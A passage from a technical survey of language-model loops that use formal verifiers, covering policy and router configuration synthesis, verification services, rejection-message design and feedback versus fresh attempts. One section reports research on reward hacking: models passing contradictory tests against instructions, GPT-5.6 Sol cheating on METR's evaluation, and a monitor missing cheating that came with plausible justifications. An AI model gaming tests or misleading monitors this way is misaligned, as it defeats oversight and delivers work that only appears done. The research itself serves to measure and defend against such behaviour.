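A specification can also be too strict, and static checks don't catch that either. Mondl and colleagues generated policies from a synthetic policy of 88 rules, 23 of which earlier researchers had coded by hand. They tested the generated policies by replaying recorded runs of agents that work with electronic medical records. On ordinary tasks, with no attempt at manipulation, the policies blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. Mondl and colleagues interpret the high block rates as evidence that their policies cover more of the 88 rules than the hand-coded version does. That may be so, but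 a policy that denied every write would have blocked all 259 runs, so high block rates could also mean that the policies are too strict.

The two written rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. The blocks may therefore follow the rules faithfully, which would mean the rules themselves are unworkable for these agents. Mondl and colleagues measured coverage but not usefulness, and they warn that developers switch off protections that get in the way. To tell a thorough policy from an obstructive one, a builder needs both requests that should succeed and requests that should fail.

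### Approving the target before the policy exists

AutoCedar goes further than static checks by settling the specification before any policy is written. A model first proposes a *schema*, the vocabulary of people, actions, things and attributes that policies can mention. It then identifies which requests each sentence of the requirements concerns, and translates each sentence into a small Cedar condition. A reviewer, either a person or another model, approves or rejects every piece. If the requirements don't say whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the system asks the reviewer.

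A program then combines the approved pieces into *floors*, which contain the requests the policy must allow, and *ceilings*, which contain all the requests it may allow. These stay fixed while the model writes and revises the policy. In the patient example, the floor and the ceiling should both contain only patients' requests for their own records.

The schema limits which rules can be written. If it records that Ana is a patient but has no attribute linking records to patients, no rule can express "own". Vatsa and colleagues give a similar example, in which band members may download their band's album. If the schema stores only a role called "band member", members of every band get access. No later check can detect this error, so someone has to catch it while reviewing the schema.

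Vatsa and colleagues tested the system on 200 requirements for which they had independently compiled correct policies. It finished 197, and all 197 resulting policies satisfied their floors and ceilings. Of these, 178 allowed the same requests as the correct policy. A model that wrote policies directly, without the reviewed target or the loop, matched the correct policy in 132 of the 200 cases.

All 19 wrong policies resulted from errors in their targets. In 16 cases, the floor contained requests that the correct policy denies, so the verifier required access that nobody should have had, as in the patient error. In two cases the ceiling excluded legitimate requests, and in one case both faults occurred. The verifier never accepted a policy that violated its target, but it accepted every policy that reached the end and was wrong about what the requirements meant.

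AutoCedar also converged on all 221 tasks of a benchmark that supplies both the schema and the target. This result shows that the loop can satisfy a given specification, but it doesn't test the translation of requirements into one. The 89% on the other 200 cases does include translation into a target, but with a correct schema supplied and with requirements that Vatsa and colleagues describe as more explicit than real documents. AutoCedar's own schema lacked the vocabulary to express 46 of 316 requests drawn from three real sets of requirements. Its policies decided 268 of the other 270 correctly.

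### Comparing code, description and annotations

Clover checks for disagreement more generally. It takes a program, a description in ordinary language and a set of formal annotations, and compares every pair in both directions, which makes six checks. In one, the verifier built into the programming language Dafny proves that the code satisfies the annotations. In each of the other five, GPT-4 is given one of the three items and writes another from it, and Clover compares the result with the original version. It compares annotations by proof in Dafny, programs by running them on a handful of test inputs, and descriptions by asking GPT-4.

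Suppose the annotations for the largest-number function lack the clause that the result must be an element of the array. The code still satisfies them, so Dafny accepts the program. But when GPT-4 writes new annotations from the description, it will probably include the clause. Dafny then cannot prove the two sets of annotations equivalent, and Clover rejects the program.

Sun and colleagues wrote 60 textbook-level programs and made four faulty versions of each, all designed to pass Dafny's own check. Clover rejected all 240 faulty versions. It also rejected 15 of the 60 correct programs, mostly because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny, but only eight when each check had ten tries. On 33 programs from another group's dataset, which people had translated by hand, it accepted 24, all correct, and rejected nine. Six of the nine were faulty, five of them because the description contradicted the conditions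 on the input.

Rewriting the annotations from the description exposed the fault in all 60 versions where only the annotations had become too weak, whereas rewriting the code from the annotations exposed it in 26. A model that reads incomplete annotations for a familiar function can presumably guess the rest and write the usual program. If a builder can run only one check, an independent reading of the description is therefore the one to keep.

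These results come from small programs and a model that is now old. Newer models should produce fewer syntax errors and so fewer false rejections. Even with a better model, Clover needs a description precise enough to determine one output for every input. If the description omits something the user wanted, and the code and annotations match the description, all six checks pass.

### Asking the user about a concrete case

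When a request has two reasonable readings, only the user can say which one they meant. Most users cannot check a formal specification, but they can say what should happen in a particular case. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*, by Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), applies this idea to the rules that network routers use to accept or refuse traffic and routes.

A router goes down an ordered list and applies the first rule that matches. Even a correct new rule can therefore affect the network differently depending on where it goes in the list. Clarify, a prototype, has GPT-4 write the new rule in isolation, along with a short specification that the user confirms. After verifying the rule, Clarify searches for an input that the router would handle differently if the rule were in one position rather than another. In one example, the router accepts a certain route if the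 new rule comes first and refuses it if the rule comes last. Clarify shows the user that route and both outcomes, then places the rule according to the user's choice.

With more positions to choose from, Clarify would use a binary search. It would collect the existing rules that overlap with the new one, ask about the middle one, and discard half of the remaining rules after each answer. A new rule that overlapped with 100 others would need about seven questions. Real access lists can contain many overlaps. At a major cloud provider, 69 of 237 access lists contained overlapping rules with conflicting actions, and 48 of those had more than 20 overlaps.

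Clarify asked the user 17 questions to build 14 routing policies for a small synthetic network. GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly the first time, so the remaining uncertainty on this network was about what the user wanted. The prototype considers only the top and bottom of the list, and Mondal and colleagues call it a toy demonstration, so the measurements of overlap are the firmer result.

For the patient rule, Cedar's tools could compare the two translations and find a case where they differ, such as whether Ana should be able to open Carl's record. A hospital administrator can answer that question without reading Cedar. The system needs both translations to find the case, so if every attempt dropped "own", there would be no difference to show. Sampling several translations independently makes that less likely. Alternative readings of a sentence also don't usually form an ordered list, so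 the number of questions may grow faster than it does for routers.

### What AWS's 99% refers to

The systems above translate a set of requirements once, but a service that checks a chatbot's answers must also translate each answer. AWS sells one such service, Automated Reasoning checks. A model extracts variables and logical rules from a company's document, and the service presents the rules in ordinary language so that people without training in logic can refine them. At run time, a model turns each answer into values for the variables, and a formal procedure checks whether those values are consistent with the rules.

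AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* recommends a separate kind of test for each translation. Generated scenarios test whether the rules are right, and sample questions and answers test whether the service interprets the language correctly. A fidelity report also scores how well the rules cover the source document and links each rule to the statements it is based on.

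A verdict of VALID applies only to what the policy's variables capture. In AWS's example, a student claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note, and the service may find the claim valid if no variable represents whether the note is fake. Similarly, a policy with a variable for whether the user is a patient, but none for whether the record is theirs, could approve the answer "you can open this record because you are a patient" when the record belongs to someone else.

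AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This is the company's own figure and, given the "up to", a best case. It could mean the share of correct responses that the service recognises (1 − ρ1), or the share of its VALID verdicts that are right, which depends on how many wrong answers the chatbot gives. Neither is the false acceptance rate, ρ0. The mathematical guarantee applies only after a model has translated the answer, so a company still has to measure ρ0 on its own policy, using wrong answers like those its chatbot produces.

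### Passing without doing the task

A generator can also exploit a gap in the specification by producing an output that passes without completing the task. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, or cheating when a coding agent does it against instructions. It can happen without any training. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied it in essay writing, where one model used separate prompts to write and score essays over repeated rounds. People scored the same essays by the same criteria, and the paper defines reward hacking as a significant divergence between the human and model scores.

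Tests make cheating easier to count. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the task descriptions. Models were told to follow the description and to stop if the tests were faulty, so any pass violated the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of tasks based on real software repositories, but only 2.9% of a comparable set of short programming problems.

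Letting models submit several times, with reports of the failed tests, raised the average pass rate across the models tested from 80% to 83% on ordinary repository tasks. It also raised the average cheating rate on a set of impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. These tasks have no honest solution, so the cheating rates do not estimate how often models cheat in normal work, but they show what may happen when a specification is wrong and the loop keeps rejecting correct outputs, as in the patient example.

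Where a task has an honest solution, one can compare the score that the loop optimises with a more realistic evaluation. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues made this comparison for agents that repeatedly revise code to improve its score, in an earlier version of their work reprinted in *SpecBench* (2026). On a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimisations raised the score without improving performance on the real task, and on a benchmark of algorithm design 46.8% did. These figures include optimisations that simply failed to carry over to realistic conditions, so they are not directly comparable with cheating rates.

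In a recent case, the treatment of such passes changed a result about 24-fold. In June 2026 METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR usually counts cheating as failure, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, and this gave about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave over 270 hours. R&D World reports that leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400, because it removed the data for several long tasks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Even the lowest depends on detection, since any cheating that METR missed still counts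 as success.

Zhong and colleagues tested several safeguards. All the rates below are for impossible tasks.

| Safeguard | Effect on cheating | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions to stop at a faulty test | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on short problems | Only from 66% to 54% on repository tasks |
| Hiding the tests | Fell to nearly zero | Models also solved fewer ordinary tasks |
| Making the tests read-only | Prevented changes to the tests | Other ways of cheating remained |
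| An option to hand the task to a person | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12% | Much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
| A second model that reads the transcript | Caught 86–89% of cases on short problems | Caught 42–65% on repository tasks |

The option to hand over is the easiest of these to add to an existing loop, and it reduced performance only slightly on ordinary tasks. The monitoring model is the least dependable in the cases that matter most. It missed some cases that came with a plausible justification, such as a claim that the code preserved compatibility with older versions.

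Hiding the tests worked best, but a feedback loop cannot hide them completely, because every rejection message reveals something about the failed test. A builder can instead keep a second set of tests outside the loop, run them once on the accepted output, and never report the results to the generator. These tests should come from the user's original request, because tests derived from the specification would miss whatever it omits.

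## Turning a rejection into a message the model can use

Verifiers report failures in formats meant for engineers or other programs. The output may run to thousands of lines, refer to variables that appear nowhere in the draft, or consist of a single word. The message writer has to turn this output into text that a language model can use to identify what to change.

In *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write configuration files for network routers and used existing tools to check each draft. This early experiment involved most of the choices that come up when turning a rejection into a message for the model.

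### Two router tasks

The first task was to translate a Cisco router's configuration into the language of Juniper routers. The configuration included settings for BGP, the protocol separate networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and for OSPF, which finds routes inside a single network. The original file served as the specification, since a correct translation preserves the router's behavior.

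The second task was to configure a network of seven routers. One router in the middle connects to a customer, and the others connect to different internet providers. The customer and the providers must be able to reach each other, but no provider may reach another through this network, a rule network engineers call *no transit*.

Each draft went through several checks in a fixed order. Batfish, a tool that analyses network configurations, first checked for invalid syntax. In the translation task, Campion then compared two configurations, checking first for components that only one of them had, and then for differences in their numerical settings and how they treated particular routes. In the network task, a Python program compared each configuration with a machine-readable plan of the network, and Batfish then tested whether the router followed its routing rules.

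The order of the checks matters because some faults prevent others from being detected. If the translation lacks a routing policy, the verifier can't compare that policy's behavior with the original's. GPT-4 also sometimes introduced a new syntax error while repairing a routing policy, so revised drafts had to pass the syntax check again.

A short script, which Mondal and colleagues call the *humanizer*, turned each finding into English by filling in the template for that type of error.

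| Check | Task | Message, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Both | This line contains a syntax error (followed by the line) |
| Structure | Translation | The original has an import policy for neighbour 2.3.4.5, but the translation has none |
| Settings | Translation | The original gives this link a cost of 1, but the translation gives it 0 |
| Behaviour | Translation | For addresses in 1.2.3.0/25, the original's export policy accepts, but the translation's rejects |
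| Network plan | Network | This interface should have the address 2.0.0.1, but it has 2.0.0.2 |
| Behaviour | Network | This rule list permits routes tagged 100:1, but it should deny them |

Every message except the syntax message states what the verifier expected and what it found, and most name the component at fault. The behaviour messages were the hardest to write, because a faulty policy may mishandle a large and irregular set of routes. In the translation task, the script gave one example route instead of describing the whole set.

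### Which errors GPT-4 repaired

In the translation task, the automatic messages led GPT-4 to repair six of the eight types of error, including invalid syntax, missing policies and wrong link costs. The other two both concerned how the router behaved. One arose because Cisco routers use a separate rule list to decide which outside routes enter BGP, whereas Juniper routers usually handle this in their ordinary BGP policies. GPT-4's translation let in routes that the original kept out. The message described this difference correctly, but GPT-4 usually changed nothing. It repaired the fault only when a person told it to add the condition "from bgp" to the policies.

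The other persistent error involved a rule that matched address ranges of a certain length or longer. GPT-4 often left out the "or longer" part. When told of the resulting difference in behaviour, it sometimes wrote a line that is not valid Juniper syntax. A second message, about the syntax error, eventually led to a correct translation.

GPT-4 also broke correct parts of the configuration and sometimes reintroduced errors it had fixed. The run still ended with a translation in which neither tool found an error.

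### Narrowing a failure to one router

In the network task, Mondal and colleagues first gave GPT-4 the no-transit rule for the whole network. GPT-4 proposed two strategies, filtering routes by the path they had taken and stopping the customer's router from advertising one provider's addresses to the rest. After correcting the syntax and the connections, the researchers sent GPT-4 the kind of counterexample a network-wide verifier produces, which is a packet that the network handles wrongly. GPT-4 then went back and forth between incorrect strategies.

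A packet that travels from one provider to another proves that the network violates the rule, but it does not show which router to change, because several routers handle the packet and changes in different places could stop it. The researchers therefore divided the rule into local ones. The middle router would tag each incoming route with the provider that sent it, and before passing routes on to a provider, it would drop those with another provider's tag. Batfish could then trace a failure to one rule list on one router, which gave better results. Since correct local rules might still fail to enforce the global one, the researchers simulated the whole network as a final check.

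The two versions differed in more than the message. In the second, people had already chosen the strategy and told GPT-4 what each router should do, which made the first drafts easier both to write and to correct. Mondal and colleagues also give no success rates for either version. The experiment is good evidence that a network-wide counterexample can fail, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from localising the errors.

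Locating an error did not always lead to a repair. For one provider, the middle router had to drop any route that carried at least one of four tags. GPT-4 wrote a single rule listing all four, which applies only to routes that carry all four. Batfish produced a counterexample, a route with one of the tags that got through. The counterexample identified the right router and rule list but didn't explain how routers apply a list of conditions, and GPT-4 still couldn't repair the rule. A person had to tell it to put each condition in a separate rule. An example in the initial instructions had not prevented the error.

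A person also had to intervene when GPT-4 placed some commands outside the block where they belong. Batfish detected the fault, but its syntax warning gave too little information about the cause. Instructions in the first prompt helped with other recurrent errors. For example, GPT-4 tended to write a command that replaces all of a route's existing tags when it should have added one, so the researchers told it always to use the keyword "additive".

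The translation took about 20 automatic prompts and 2 human ones, and the network took 12 automatic and 2 human. Mondal and colleagues call the ratio of automatic to human prompts "leverage". They had no programmatic access to GPT-4, so they pasted the automatic prompts into ChatGPT by hand. The counts therefore show how many prompts a script could have written, not how much labour a working system saved. They come from one configuration and one small network, in experiments that Mondal and colleagues describe as very preliminary.

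### One rejection in five versions

A loop that rejects the mistranslated patient rule, which let every patient read every record, could send the model any of the following messages.

| Message | What it gives the generator |
|---|---|
| The policy is wrong. | The verdict |
| The policy decides 3 of 40 test requests wrongly. | The extent of the failure |
| Ana asks to open Carl's record. Expected: deny. Found: allow. | A counterexample, with the expected and actual results |
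| The same, plus: the rule "patients may read records" allowed this. | The location |
| The same, plus: require that the record belongs to the person asking. | The repair |

The more detailed versions require more from the verifier. A test suite can produce the first three, but the fourth requires a tool that records which rule made the decision, and the fifth requires a person or program that can already repair the policy. The message writer must also decide how many failed requests to include, since a generator shown only one might treat it as a special case and add a rule about Ana and Carl.

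### Concrete cases against a bare verdict

*Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy, 2026) tested messages much like the first three while keeping the rest of the loop the same. In each of 30 tasks, Gemini 3 Flash Preview had to turn a description into a *regular expression*, a pattern that accepts some strings and rejects others. For each task, a program used a reference expression to generate 12 strings the answer should accept and 12 it should reject. The model had up to four attempts to get all 24 right.

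| Message after a failed attempt | Tasks solved, of 30 | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt only) | 5 | 1.00 |
| A general request to correct the expression | 8 | 2.77 |
| The number of failed tests | 7 | 2.83 |
| Up to four strings that the expression got wrong | 27 | 2.53 |

The gap between 27 and 8 is too large to be chance, and extra attempts cannot explain it, because the model made slightly fewer attempts when it received counterexamples. The counterexamples also showed the direction of each error, since a wrongly rejected string means the expression is too narrow and a wrongly accepted one means it is too broad. The count of failed tests lacked this information and worked no better than the general request.

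However, the strings in the messages came from the same 24 tests that decided success. Over four attempts, the model could receive three messages and see up to half of the tests. In a separate run with up to seven attempts, all 30 expressions passed, although revisions broke 99 test results while fixing 311. A program then searched for more strings on which each expression disagreed with the reference, and the model could make up to two more repairs. Afterward, seven of the 30 expressions were still wrong on some strings.

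Some of these later counterexamples may even have made the model's expression fit the request less well. One task was to match strings that contain "dog", a character or a numeral. The model's expression at first accepted any string containing "dog", as the description seems to require. After the extra counterexamples, it accepted only "dog" and certain single characters, so it would reject "hotdog". The reference expression was presumably based on a different reading of the description.

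Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, gave models a harder version of the task. The model received strings labelled as accepted or rejected, with no description, and had to find the expression behind them. The verifier could calculate exactly where a candidate and the target differed, so it accepted only correct answers. In the control condition, the model received increasing numbers of randomly chosen strings, while in the others it received strings that its last attempt had got wrong.

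The table shows gpt-oss-120b's success rates on the hardest group in each of two sets of expressions. The simple set uses three letters and a few operators, and its hardest group has repetitions nested four deep. The extended set is closer to the patterns programmers write.

| Condition | Simple set | Extended set |
|---|---|---|
| Random labelled strings | 3.2% | 38.9% |
| Counterexamples | 23.8% | 68.5% |
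| Counterexamples, with reflection and repair | 38.1% | 74.1% |

Liu and colleagues' headline results, the rises from 3.2% to 38.1% and from 38.9% to 74.1%, compare the first row with the last. Counterexamples alone account for about 21 of the 35 percentage points gained on the simple set and about 30 of 35 on the extended set. The rest came from extra steps in which the model reviewed its last explanation and a program checked its new candidates. The gain also depends on the model, since GPT-5.4 with the full system and its highest reasoning setting solved 85.7% of the hardest simple group.

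The verifier in this experiment knew the target expression. In practice, counterexamples would usually have to come from tests or known constraints, which find fewer of the differences, so the improvement could be smaller.

### When the verifier has no readable counterexample

Some verifiers cannot supply a usable counterexample. *ExVerus* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for Verus, a tool that proves programs written in Rust correct. To prove something about a loop, a person or model must usually supply *loop invariants*, statements that are true before the loop starts and remain true after every pass. When an invariant fails, Verus reports the failure and its line, but not whether the invariant is too weak, too strong or false.

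In one example, the program finds the largest number in an array. Verus translated the proof into a 7,083-line query for its logic solver, which returned "unknown" and a 3,130-line log. The researchers could extract a partial counterexample from the log, with an array of 1,681 elements, most without values.

ExVerus has the language model write a much smaller query about the original program. The model may simplify the problem, for instance by assuming that the array has two elements. For the same failure, the solver returned the array [−1, −1] with a running maximum of 0. This state is impossible because the array's maximum is −1, which suggests that the invariants are too weak to exclude it.

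A model may write the query incorrectly, and a false counterexample would misdirect the next revision. For invariant errors, ExVerus therefore tests each counterexample before using it. It copies the loop body into a separate function, inserts the counterexample's values, and uses Verus to check whether the invariant fails at the expected point. ExVerus does not test counterexamples for other types of error.

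The full system also sorts errors by cause, proposes five repairs at a time and ranks them. Yang and colleagues compared it with a loop that sends the model only Verus's error messages, and with a simpler version of ExVerus that gives the model unchecked counterexamples and asks for a repair. The table shows the percentage of proofs completed on three of their benchmarks.

| Benchmark and model | Error messages | Simple counterexample version | Full ExVerus |
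|---|---|---|---|
| VerusBench, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 60.3 | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| VerusBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 88.4 |
| DafnyBench, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.1 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| HumanEval, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.8 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 41.2 |

Simply adding counterexamples to the prompt helped DeepSeek, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained little or nothing. The prompt for this simple version also included expert advice on repairing proofs, which may explain part of DeepSeek's gains. For Claude, the stronger model, most of the improvement came from what the full system did with the counterexamples.

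A counterexample can serve as a quick test for filtering revisions, even when showing it to the generator does little to improve the next draft. In a test on 187 proofs that each had one faulty invariant, the researchers checked whether each proposed repair ruled out the counterexample. Of the repairs that did, 71% passed Verus, compared with 25% of those that did not.

### Pointing to a faulty step in the model's reasoning

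A counterexample shows that a draft fails, but the generator still has to find the reasoning mistake that caused the failure. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents LORIS, a tool that looks for that mistake directly. It also works on loop invariants, but for C programs.

In one example, a variable *a* starts at 0, and a loop with counter *j* runs *m* times, adding 1 to *a* or subtracting 1 from it on each pass. The task is to prove that *a* ends between −*m* and *m*. GPT-4o correctly proposed that *a* always lies between −(*j* − 1) and *j* − 1, but it failed to state that *j* never exceeds *m* + 1. When told that its invariants were correct but insufficient, the model replaced its good invariant with the statement it was trying to prove, which does not work as an invariant.

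LORIS instead has the model prove, in numbered steps, that its invariants are sufficient. A separate session of the same model translates each step into a logical implication, and an SMT solver tests it. In one step, the model wrote that *j* is greater than *m* when the loop ends, so *j* must equal *m* + 1. The solver rejected this because the invariants also allowed *j* to be *m* + 2. The rejection message included the step and a note that the first statement does not imply the second. The model then added the missing limit on *j* and kept its other invariants.

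Each message has four parts: the condition the model was trying to prove, the step that failed, the invalid implication, and the kind of mistake. The mistake is either an unsupported assumption or a conclusion that does not follow.

On 460 C programs, each run five times, LORIS with GPT-4.1 succeeded in 93.1% of runs, while two tools that send the model counterexamples succeeded in 84.6% and 84.9%. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, LORIS had no advantage over the better of the two (81.9% against 82.6%). Li and colleagues take the overall results as support for detailed messages about reasoning, but the three systems differ in many other ways. The other two build answers from fragments of several model responses, and LORIS used roughly two to four times as many input tokens per success with GPT-4.1. Testing both kinds of message in the same loop would provide stronger evidence.

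The translation into logic also introduces errors. Li and colleagues checked 108 translated steps by hand and found 90 correct. A wrong translation can produce a message about a mistake the model never made, or miss a real one. Either error can waste a round but cannot make the loop accept a wrong proof, because a separate verifier, Frama-C, still checks the invariants.

Messages about single steps also cannot correct a wrong view of the whole program. In one failed case, the proof depended on the fact that one branch of the program can never run. GPT-4.1 treated the branch as reachable, and after feedback it tried to correct the details of what would happen there. The router experiment avoided this problem because people had chosen a workable strategy before the messages about single steps began.

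### How many failures to report, and for how long

Sending every failure at once gives the generator the most information, but the failures may repeat each other or depend on an earlier fault. Yang and colleagues compared sending ten counterexamples with sending one for their 187 faulty proofs, allowing a single repair attempt. The generator repaired 106 proofs with ten counterexamples and 100 with one, a difference small enough to be chance.

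The coverage of the counterexamples seems to matter more than their number. Liu and colleagues grouped strings that fail for the same reason into one pattern. For example, `S[0-9]#run` stands for the ten strings from `S0#run` to `S9#run`. The full system found 18 of 21 simple expressions with repetitions nested two deep when it received grouped counterexamples, and 10 when it received individual strings. With repetitions nested three deep, it found 16 with grouping and 11 without. Each expression was run only once, so the exact differences are uncertain, but grouping also helped on the extended set.

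Designers of a loop must also decide whether to keep old rejections in the prompt. *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs* (Medley and Manolios, 2026) tested this choice on proofs that a function always finishes. These proofs usually use a *measure*, a formula that gives each call a natural number, which must get smaller every time the function calls itself. Since natural numbers cannot decrease forever, the function must stop.

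Suppose a function takes integers *x* and *y* and, as long as *x* is not negative, calls itself with *x* + *y* and *y* − 1. Using *x* as the measure fails, because if *x* is 0 and *y* is 5, the next value of *x* is 5. A message could report this counterexample. The formula (*y* + 1)² + 2*x* works, since it decreases by 1 on every call.

The theorem prover ACL2s first checked that a proposed measure was valid code and then tried to prove that it decreases. If the proof failed, the loop sent the model a counterexample when ACL2s could find one and a diagnosis when it could not. In nine ablations, Medley and Manolios varied the content of the message. At the lowest level, the model received no feedback and tried again. Higher levels added the last attempt, then any errors in its code, then the reasons for a failed proof. They tested these levels with and without a history of earlier attempts,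 and gave the model thirty minutes per problem.

For both models tested, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, the best version of the feedback reported code errors and failed proofs but included no history. Adding the history led to fewer solutions. The theorem prover's complete output, as a human user would see it, also did worse than shorter messages. With gpt-oss-120b, sending no feedback ranked among the four best versions, so several kinds of message were worse than none. Similarly, in graph colouring, repeated sampling did about as well as the feedback loop.

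Liu and colleagues, by contrast, kept every counterexample from earlier rounds, and their loop did well. The two results may be compatible, because a string that belongs to the target language still belongs to it whatever the model proposes next, whereas an error in an abandoned measure may be irrelevant to a new one. A program also tested each new candidate against all the old counterexamples and returned it for repair if it failed any, much as counterexample-guided synthesis requires, so the loop did not rely on the model to remember them. Without this check, the number of expressions found fell from 18 to 14 of 21 at two levels of nesting and from 16 to 14 at three. A builder can do the same by storing old counterexamples as tests and reporting only those that the current draft fails.

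### How much of the repair to give away

In the router experiment, GPT-4 corrected the fault when told how to repair it, but not when given only a description of it. Once a person has found such a repair, they can add it to the template for that type of error, but it needs maintenance because a change in the tool can make it wrong. AutoVerus, an earlier system for Verus proofs, has hand-written repair instructions for each type of error. Yang and colleagues tested it on VerusBench with a newer release of Verus. With DeepSeek-V3.1, it completed 24.7% of the proofs, while the loop that sent only error messages completed 60.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute part of AutoVerus's weak performance to the change of release.

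A repair can also be too specific. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) had language models write lists of rules for moving a robot through a grid. The robot must visit three goals in order while avoiding a moving obstacle, and it sometimes slips sideways. The same rules should work on many maps, including ones the model has never seen. For each training map, a model checker calculates the probability that the robot meets each requirement.

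If the rules fail, the message covers up to three requirements, starting with those the rules miss by the widest margin. For each requirement, it describes the two positions from which the robot is most likely to reach a state where failure is certain. It gives the rule that applied in each position, the moves that rule allowed, and the properties and immediate risk of every possible move. Arya and colleagues leave out which move is best so that the model does not write a rule for just that position.

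In one example, the robot's probability of avoiding the obstacle on the way to the first goal was 0.187, below the required 0.7. The message showed that rule 3 had allowed a downward move with a 15% risk of collision, and that this move had the property "risky". In its next answer, the model excluded risky moves from rule 3. That change applies to every map, whereas an instruction to move left from that square would have helped on only one.

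On grid worlds, the finished rules met all requirements on about 90% of maps that the model had not seen, compared with at most 77% for the other methods tested. Arya and colleagues also report that using the model checker's feedback covered a larger share of maps than starting again independently. These comparisons test the whole system or the whole message, so they do not show how much withholding the best move helped. The reason for withholding it still holds for outputs that must work on new cases. A router configuration has to work on only one network, so naming the exact repair is less risky, as long as a verifier checks the result.

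## Revising the draft, starting afresh or splitting the task

When a verifier rejects a draft, the controller can pass the rejection to the model for revision, discard the draft and ask the original question again, or divide the task into parts that the verifier can check separately. A careful rejection message is worth its cost only if revising the draft solves more tasks than the other two options would for the same money.

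### Comparing feedback with fresh attempts

A feedback loop usually beats a single attempt, but extra attempts alone can produce that gain. A fair test of whether the verifier's reasons for rejecting a draft help keeps the verifier and the budget the same and changes only the generator's input. In the first condition, the generator starts afresh each time, as in repeated sampling. In the second, it is given its failed drafts, marked only as wrong. The third adds the verifier's reasons, which are worth writing if this condition beats the other two.

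The same number of attempts can require different amounts of computation, because a loop that keeps its history sends the model a longer prompt each round. If the task description is as long as one failed draft plus the verifier's message, fifteen rounds with the full history send the model 120 times that length of text, while fifteen fresh attempts send only 15 times. *VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues) instead counts the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model generates, and reports the probability of success within T tokens. This is fairer than counting attempts when methods generate very different amounts of text, but it leaves out the text that the model reads.

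### GPT-4 on four kinds of problem

Stechly and colleagues ran the comparison in 2024 with GPT-4, on 100 problems from each of four domains: graph colouring, Game of 24, and two versions of Blocksworld, one with disguised names. In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. A mathematics library evaluated the Game of 24 answers, and VAL checked the Blocksworld plans.

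The loop sent GPT-4 up to 15 rounds of feedback, and the prompt contained every earlier attempt and its feedback. The feedback was a bare rejection, the first error, or a list of every error. In Game of 24, the only possible error is a wrong total, so a full list would add nothing to the first error. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld |
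|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Most common of 15 answers, no verifier | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |
| GPT-4 as its own verifier | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier, bare rejection | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound verifier, every error | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Sound verifier, 15 fresh attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Sound verifier, 25 fresh attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

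In graph colouring, telling the model why its answer was wrong added nothing. Making fifteen fresh attempts per graph solved 40 graphs, while revising after being told the first faulty edge solved 37. The extra attempts helped only because a verifier could recognise a correct one, since taking the most common of the 15 answers did no better than asking once.

The result was different in Blocksworld, where the model solved 87 of 100 problems when the verifier named the first error, compared with 60 when it only rejected the answer and 68 with fresh attempts. The 19-point gap between naming the first error and fresh attempts is unlikely to be due to chance, and even with 25 fresh attempts the model solved only 72. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the level of feedback made very little difference and that most of the gain came from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. That conclusion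 fits the other three domains well but understates the effect of feedback in Blocksworld.

The kind of error may explain the split. When VAL reports that the fourth action is impossible, the first three actions were possible, so GPT-4 can keep them and change the rest. A faulty edge in a colouring doesn't identify a part to keep, because recolouring either end may create a clash elsewhere. The generator must also be able to interpret the message. Disguised Blocksworld has the same problems and validator, but feedback naming the first error led to only 8 correct plans there, about as many as fresh attempts did.

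In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o-mini find meeting times that suit several people's calendars. The model succeeded consistently less often when told only that a time didn't work than when given a full list of conflicts, while naming just the first conflict worked about as well as the full list. In verified programming, by contrast, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that, for the same number of generated tokens, writing whole programs from scratch worked better than a Reflexion-style loop that showed the model the verifier's errors. They tested a 34-billion-parameter model on 15 problems in Dafny and Coq, a proof assistant. One explanation they offer is that the model was poor at responding to errors in languages it had rarely seen.

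### GPT-4 as its own verifier

Stechly and colleagues also measured how well GPT-4 verified proposed solutions in each domain. The values of J follow from their counts.

| Domain | ρ0 | ρ1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|
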